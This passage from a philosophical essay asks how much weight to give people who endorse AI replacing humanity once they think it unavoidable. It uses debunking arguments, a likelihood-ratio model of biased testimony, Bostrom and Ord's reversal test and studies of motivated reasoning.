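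Even a successful debunking argument shows only that a belief is unjustified, not that it is false. So critics of succession cannot conclude that H is better just because the engineer has no good grounds for preferring S1. People can also use such arguments against either side, which was Richard Ngo's complaint about Jan Kulveit's account of successionism.

A successionist could, for example, try to debunk the preference for H. Evolution favoured creatures that protected their own kind, whether or not their kind was worth protecting, so our attachment to humanity may be no evidence that humanity is valuable. Kahane warns that such arguments are hard to limit to one target. Evolution also explains why we think pleasure good and pain bad, and S1 is supposed to be good largely because the AIs in it are happy. A successionist who dismisses attachment to humanity on evolutionary grounds may therefore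 have to dismiss concern for happy machines as well. An explanation that appeals to lost hope is easier to limit, because it applies only to people who have lost hope.

Kahane also notes that these arguments assume a truth about value that does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Some philosophers think instead that our deepest concerns create values. On their view, the engineer's concerns cannot be faulted for missing an independent truth about value, because there is none. But if succession is good from her point of view because of what she cares about, her endorsement is no evidence that it is good from anyone else's.

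Most debunking in everyday life concerns upbringing and education. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later realised that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between analytic truths (roughly, those that hold because of what words mean) and synthetic ones, while Harvard-trained philosophers tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. An engineer might similarly notice that she would probably reject succession if she had taken a job at a hospital instead of an AI company.

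The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that a person with good reasons for a belief could regard such a background as luck. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, argues against this with a thought experiment. You watch a short video and then read some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. The data convince you that they do. The experimenters later write to say that hidden images in the video primed half of the participants to find the data convincing, but they won't tell you which half you were in. You can't reasonably reply that pets do help, that you believe they do, and that you were therefore lucky enough to escape the priming, because that reply relies on the judgement you now have reason to doubt.

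Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. White had considered a stricter principle, on which people should lose confidence unless they have independent reason to think themselves reliable. He worried that it would lead to a very general scepticism, since nobody can independently prove that all their beliefs are reliable. Vavova's principle avoids this problem because it does not require people to revise a belief merely because they could be wrong.

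By her standard, the mere possibility that the engineer adapted is no reason to discount her view. There would be a reason if the engineer had changed her ranking soon after losing hope for H, without meeting a new argument in between, or if most of her colleagues had done so. There may also be intermediate cases, like the "gray cases" that Yarandi (2023) discusses in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, in which an irrelevant influence on a belief is worrying but does not justify giving up the belief.

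### The likelihood ratio of an endorsement

Vavova adds in a note that a 70 per cent chance of having been primed should worry us much more than a 30 per cent chance. This suggests that an endorsement gradually loses weight as the chance of priming rises, and a simple model shows at what rate.

Take the people who think succession unavoidable, and suppose that each either endorses it or rejects it, where rejecting it means ranking H above S1. (People who are merely reconciled to succession count as rejecting it, however warmly they talk about it.) A share *m* endorse succession whatever its merits. The others judge it on its merits but make mistakes. They endorse it with probability *a* if it is good and with probability *b* if it is bad. The probability that a randomly chosen person endorses succession is then

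- *m* + (1 − *m*)*a* if succession is good, and
- *m* + (1 − *m*)*b* if it is bad.

The likelihood ratio of an endorsement is the first expression divided by the second:

[*m* + (1 − *m*)*a*] / [*m* + (1 − *m*)*b*]

To update on an endorsement, a listener multiplies their prior odds on the claim by this ratio. Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.2 and *m* is 0.5. Then 50 people in every 100 endorse succession whether it is good or bad. Of the other 50, 30 endorse it if it is good and 10 if it is bad. That makes 80 endorsements if succession is good and 60 if it is bad, a ratio of 1.33. A listener who began with even odds should now think it 57 per cent likely that succession is good.

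| Share *m* who endorse regardless | Endorsers per 100 if succession is good | Endorsers per 100 if it is bad | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is good, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 72 | 44 | 1.64 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 60 | 1.33 | 57% |
| 0.7 | 88 | 76 | 1.16 | 54% |
| 0.9 | 96 | 92 | 1.04 | 51% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 50% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured *m*, *a* or *b*. But as long as *a* is larger than *b*, an endorsement loses all its weight only when *m* reaches 1. The philosopher Derek Parfit described that limiting case in writing about attitudes with an evolutionary explanation. He argued that if we would all have an attitude "even if it was not justified", the fact that we have it is no reason to think it justified. Someone who says that the approval of people who expect succession counts for nothing is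 claiming that every one of them would approve regardless.

However, an endorsement loses most of its weight as evidence while only a minority of people are biased. When three people in ten endorse succession regardless, an endorsement raises a listener's confidence from 50 to 62 per cent instead of to 75, which is about half the increase. *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022) finds a similar effect, called desensitisation, in a model of elections. When voters want to think well of a politician, their opinions depend less on how the politician performs.

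A listener who does not know *m* can use an average of its possible values. If they think *m* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.9, they should treat a single endorsement as if *m* were 0.45, which gives a ratio of about 1.39. They should also adjust *m* for what they know about the speaker. Endorsers who think humanity could easily survive have no need to make the best of its end, so *m* should be low for them unless money or loyalty biases them instead. It should also be lower for endorsers who know that losing hope may have influenced them and still endorse succession after taking this into account, since that influence is no longer covert in Colburn's sense.

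Testimony about succession may also be weak because even unbiased people judge the question poorly. The values of 0.6 and 0.2 assume that they are fairly good at judging whether a world of machine minds would be better than ours. If they are barely better than chance, with *a* at 0.45 and *b* at 0.35, an endorsement has a ratio of only 1.29 even when nobody is biased. The probability someone ends up with also depends on where they started. Someone who thought it 10 per cent likely that succession is good would raise that to 25 per cent on hearing an endorsement with a ratio of 3, and to 13 per cent on hearing one with a ratio of 1.33.

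Several endorsements can add up. If ten people each give an endorsement with a ratio of 1.33, the combined ratio is about 18, which would take a listener from even odds to 95 per cent. This assumes that they judged independently, which engineers who work in the same office and read the same essays have not done. If nine of them are repeating what the tenth told them, the ten endorsements are worth hardly more than one.

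### Rejections and the bias towards humanity

Someone who thinks succession unavoidable and still calls it bad gives stronger evidence than a colleague who calls it good. None of the people who endorse succession regardless will ever reject it, so every rejection comes from somebody who judged it on its merits. The likelihood ratio of a rejection is

(1 − *m*)(1 − *a*) / [(1 − *m*)(1 − *b*)] = (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*)

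The share *m* cancels out of the ratio as long as it is below 1. With the same values for *a* and *b*, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and a listener who began with even odds should think it 33 per cent likely that succession is good. If *m* is 0.9, an endorsement raises the listener's estimate by one percentage point and a rejection lowers it by 17. Rejections will be rare, at 4 in every 100 opinions if succession is good and 8 if it is bad, but each is much stronger evidence than an endorsement. The AI developer whom Teslo quotes gave this kind of testimony, though about handover and not extinction.

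Departures can have a similar effect even if nobody is biased. Tim Mulgan has pointed out that nearly all philosophers think Robert Nozick's thought experiment of an "experience machine", which would give people any experiences they liked, refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates are not convinced, he says, but few of those become philosophers. Suppose that *m* is 0 and that half of the people who reject succession leave the AI industry. If succession is good, 60 endorsers and 20 rejecters remain out of every 100 people, so 75 per cent of those who stay are endorsers. If it is bad, 20 endorsers and 40 rejecters remain, so 33 per cent are endorsers. An endorsement from someone who stayed therefore has a ratio of 2.25 instead of 3. A rejection from someone who stayed has a ratio of 0.375 instead of 0.5, which makes it stronger evidence than if nobody had left.

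So far the model assumes that nobody has a bias against succession. But some people would reject it however good it was, out of attachment to their own kind, fear of change or reactance. If *r* is the share who do so, the share who judge on the merits is 1 − *m* − *r*, and the ratio of a rejection becomes

[*r* + (1 − *m* − *r*)(1 − *a*)] / [*r* + (1 − *m* − *r*)(1 − *b*)]

If *m* is 0 and *r* is 0.5, this is 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. A rejection is then much weaker evidence than before, and lowers a listener's confidence from 50 to 44 per cent rather than 33.

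| Endorse regardless (*m*) | Reject regardless (*r*) | Ratio of an endorsement | Ratio of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.42 | 0.74 |

If only one of the biases is present, it weakens only the opinion it favours. Where many people would reject succession regardless, an endorsement keeps its full weight because the endorser has gone against the prevailing bias. A successionist can fairly say this about the general public, and a critic can fairly say the reverse about an office where everyone takes succession for granted.

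One possible source of *r* is status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of California electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and others with a much less reliable one. The researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In each group, about 60 per cent chose the combination they already had, and fewer than 6 per cent chose the one the other group had.

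Bostrom and Ord propose a reversal test to detect status quo bias. They would ask people who think that making everyone more intelligent would have bad consequences whether making everyone less intelligent would be good. Most would say no, which commits them to thinking that human intelligence is already at the best level, or at least a better one than any nearby. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so they need to explain it. If they cannot, they should suspect themselves of status quo bias.

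Some people can explain why they prefer things as they are. For example, clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people of the present average height, so making everyone four inches taller would have drawbacks and bring no obvious benefit. A preference backed by a reason of this kind passes the test.

The choice between H and S1 does not fit the test neatly, because the two differ by more than a small change in the amount of something. Bostrom and Ord themselves expect the test to be less conclusive for very large changes. But one can adapt their idea by swapping the roles of humans and machines. Suppose conscious machines have lived contentedly on Earth for ten thousand years, and someone proposes replacing them with humans. A person who rejects succession because they think human lives are worth more than machine lives should welcome this proposal.

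A person who objects to both replacements needs a reason. They might say it is wrong to do away with those who already exist for the sake of others who do not. Bostrom and Ord discuss a similar view, that we should benefit people who exist anyway but have no general reason to create happy new ones. This is a serious reason to prefer H, though it would also protect machines if they had been here first. A person who has no such reason and simply sides with whoever is already there probably belongs to the share *r*. Someone who favours humans in both cases is free of status quo bias but might still be biased towards their own kind, which the exchange cannot detect.

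Status quo bias can also favour succession. Bostrom and Ord note that people may regard either the present state of affairs or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes as the status quo. They imagine a poison in the water supply that slightly damages everyone's brain, and a therapy that raises intelligence just enough to compensate. Most of us would approve of the therapy. When the poison later disappears, people will become cleverer than they ever were, and hardly anyone would want to put poison back in the water to prevent it. The same increase that looked like a risky change now looks like the natural course of events. Similarly, people who expect AI to replace humanity may come to see succession as the natural course and its prevention as the risky change. They can check for this bias with the counterfactual test.

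### Whether what wins out tends to be better

A successionist might object that inevitability is itself evidence of merit. Better tools and theories usually displace worse ones, so if machines are certain to displace us, perhaps they are better too. In that case, people who came to approve of succession after concluding that it was unavoidable made a sensible inference.

It can be sensible to infer that an outcome is good from the fact that it will happen, if it would have been less likely had it been bad. Suppose a good succession has an 80 per cent chance of happening because nobody tries to stop it, whereas people try to stop a bad one and succeed half the time, which leaves a 40 per cent chance. Learning that succession will happen then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and raises a listener's probability that it is good from 50 to 67 per cent. The students in the speed-limit experiment may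 have reasoned this way.

But most arguments that succession is unavoidable, including Sutton's four reasons, imply that people could not stop it even if it were bad. If Sutton is right, succession is equally likely to happen whether it would be good or bad, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A successionist who wants to argue that succession is good because it is inevitable therefore has to claim that humanity could have prevented a bad one, and this makes inevitability harder to defend.

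The inference could also hold if the process that picks the winner favours good outcomes without anyone intending it. Bostrom and Ord examine a similar argument about evolution, which might seem to have given every human trait its best value already. They conclude that it works only if

- the trait plays the same part in life now as it did when evolution shaped it,
- its costs and benefits have not changed,
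- evolution had enough time to find the best value, and
- the trait contributes to well-being as it once contributed to reproduction.

The size of the heart in proportion to the body may meet all of these conditions, but human intelligence does not. Large brains, for instance, used to be hard to sustain because food was scarce, and a capacity for cruelty may have helped our ancestors reproduce without making anybody's life better.

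Competition between AI companies or between countries meets the corresponding conditions poorly. It would select whatever is useful, profitable or powerful, and an unfeeling machine can be all of these. S2, the future without any consciousness, could therefore win as easily as S1, or more easily if feelings proved a disadvantage. There has also been little time to test the alternatives through competition, and once humanity is gone there will be no second attempt. When a better bicycle displaces a worse one, riders choose it because they have tried it and like it, but people would have no such choice in a succession they could not refuse.

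Even if the inevitability of AI succession were a good reason to approve of it, the approval of people who reasoned this way would add little evidence. Someone who already believes succession is unavoidable can draw the same conclusion without them. Counting both the inevitability and the approval based on it would count the same evidence twice.

### Telling motivated reasoning from honest updating

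Applying the model requires an estimate of *m*, and the share of people who endorse succession is not enough to determine *m*. Suppose 94 per cent of a company's staff endorse succession. This could happen if succession is good and *m* is 0.85, because 85 people in every 100 would endorse it regardless and 9 of the other 15 would endorse it on its merits. It could also happen if succession is bad and *m* is 0.925, because 92.5 would endorse it regardless and 1.5 of the other 7.5 would endorse it by mistake.

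Political scientists and economists have met the same difficulty in studying politics. Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020) notes that two people who disagree at a given moment may have begun with different beliefs, heard different news or distorted what they heard. Only distortion is motivated reasoning. Watching people change their minds is not enough either. Little and Nunnari explain in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (2025) that we cannot tell whether someone has updated correctly unless we know how probable the new information was if the claim was true and if it was false. They credit several earlier writers, including James Druckman and Mary McGrath in 2019, with recognising the problem.

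If an engineer comes to view succession more favourably after reading a forecast of rapid progress, her opinion alone doesn't show why she changed her mind. She could be rationalising, or she could have learned from the forecast how capable the machines will be and honestly concluded that they will make worthy heirs.

Ditto (2019) defends a meta-analysis of political bias against this problem, replying that it drew on the studies least open to such an alternative explanation. Kahan (2016) points out that a motive may shape both a person's original opinion and their assessment of new evidence, so they can appear to be merely judging the evidence in light of their opinion. He suggests changing how the evidence bears on the motive to see whether the assessment changes too.

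Thaler designed an experiment in which honest updating and motivated reasoning should give different results. Participants guessed a figure, such as a crime statistic, choosing a number they thought the true figure was equally likely to be above or below. A source that might or might not be truthful then told them the figure was higher or lower than their guess. By their own estimate, a truthful source and a false one were equally likely to send that message, so it gave them no evidence about whether the source was truthful. Yet participants tended to trust messages that supported what they wanted to believe.

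Nobody knows a true figure for the value of S1, so this method cannot test an endorsement directly, but it could test related beliefs. For example, successionists could guess what share of AI researchers expect machines to become conscious. If they mostly trusted messages saying the share was higher than their guess, they would show a bias in a belief that supports their view.

Little and Nunnari test for motivated reasoning with a method that doesn't require a correct answer. People who learn from information honestly should reach the same conclusion whatever order they receive it in. In the first experiment, participants read about proposals from recent American ballots, along with reasons for or against them and examples of politicians who supported or opposed them. An endorsement from the participant's own party moved opinion more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. People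 who sincerely think that their party supports better policies should give weight to its endorsements, so this difference doesn't by itself show bias. Participants who saw the endorsements first were no more swayed by them than those who saw them last, so the experiment gave no sign of motivated reasoning.

In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari told participants which side to argue for. Some learned their side only after reading about the proposal. In this group, those who argued for the proposal were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against it. Among participants who knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. Both groups had the same information and task, so knowing their side in advance probably affected how they read the information.

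An experiment on succession could use the same design. One group would read a forecast that succession is unavoidable, then arguments for and against welcoming it. The other group would read the arguments first, then the forecast. If people only treated inevitability as evidence that succession is good, the forecast would affect both groups equally. If those who read the forecast first endorsed succession more often, the forecast probably changed how they weighed the arguments. The researchers would still have to allow for people's tendency to remember the beginning and end of a text better than the middle.

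Little and Nunnari's results also bear on whose testimony to trust. Their participants showed motivated reasoning when they had to argue for a side, but not when they merely learned which side their party was on. Unlike these participants, successionists and their critics chose their sides, but the best-known people on both sides spend a lot of time arguing. Someone who has never had to defend either view in public may be less biased about succession, but probably also knows less about it.
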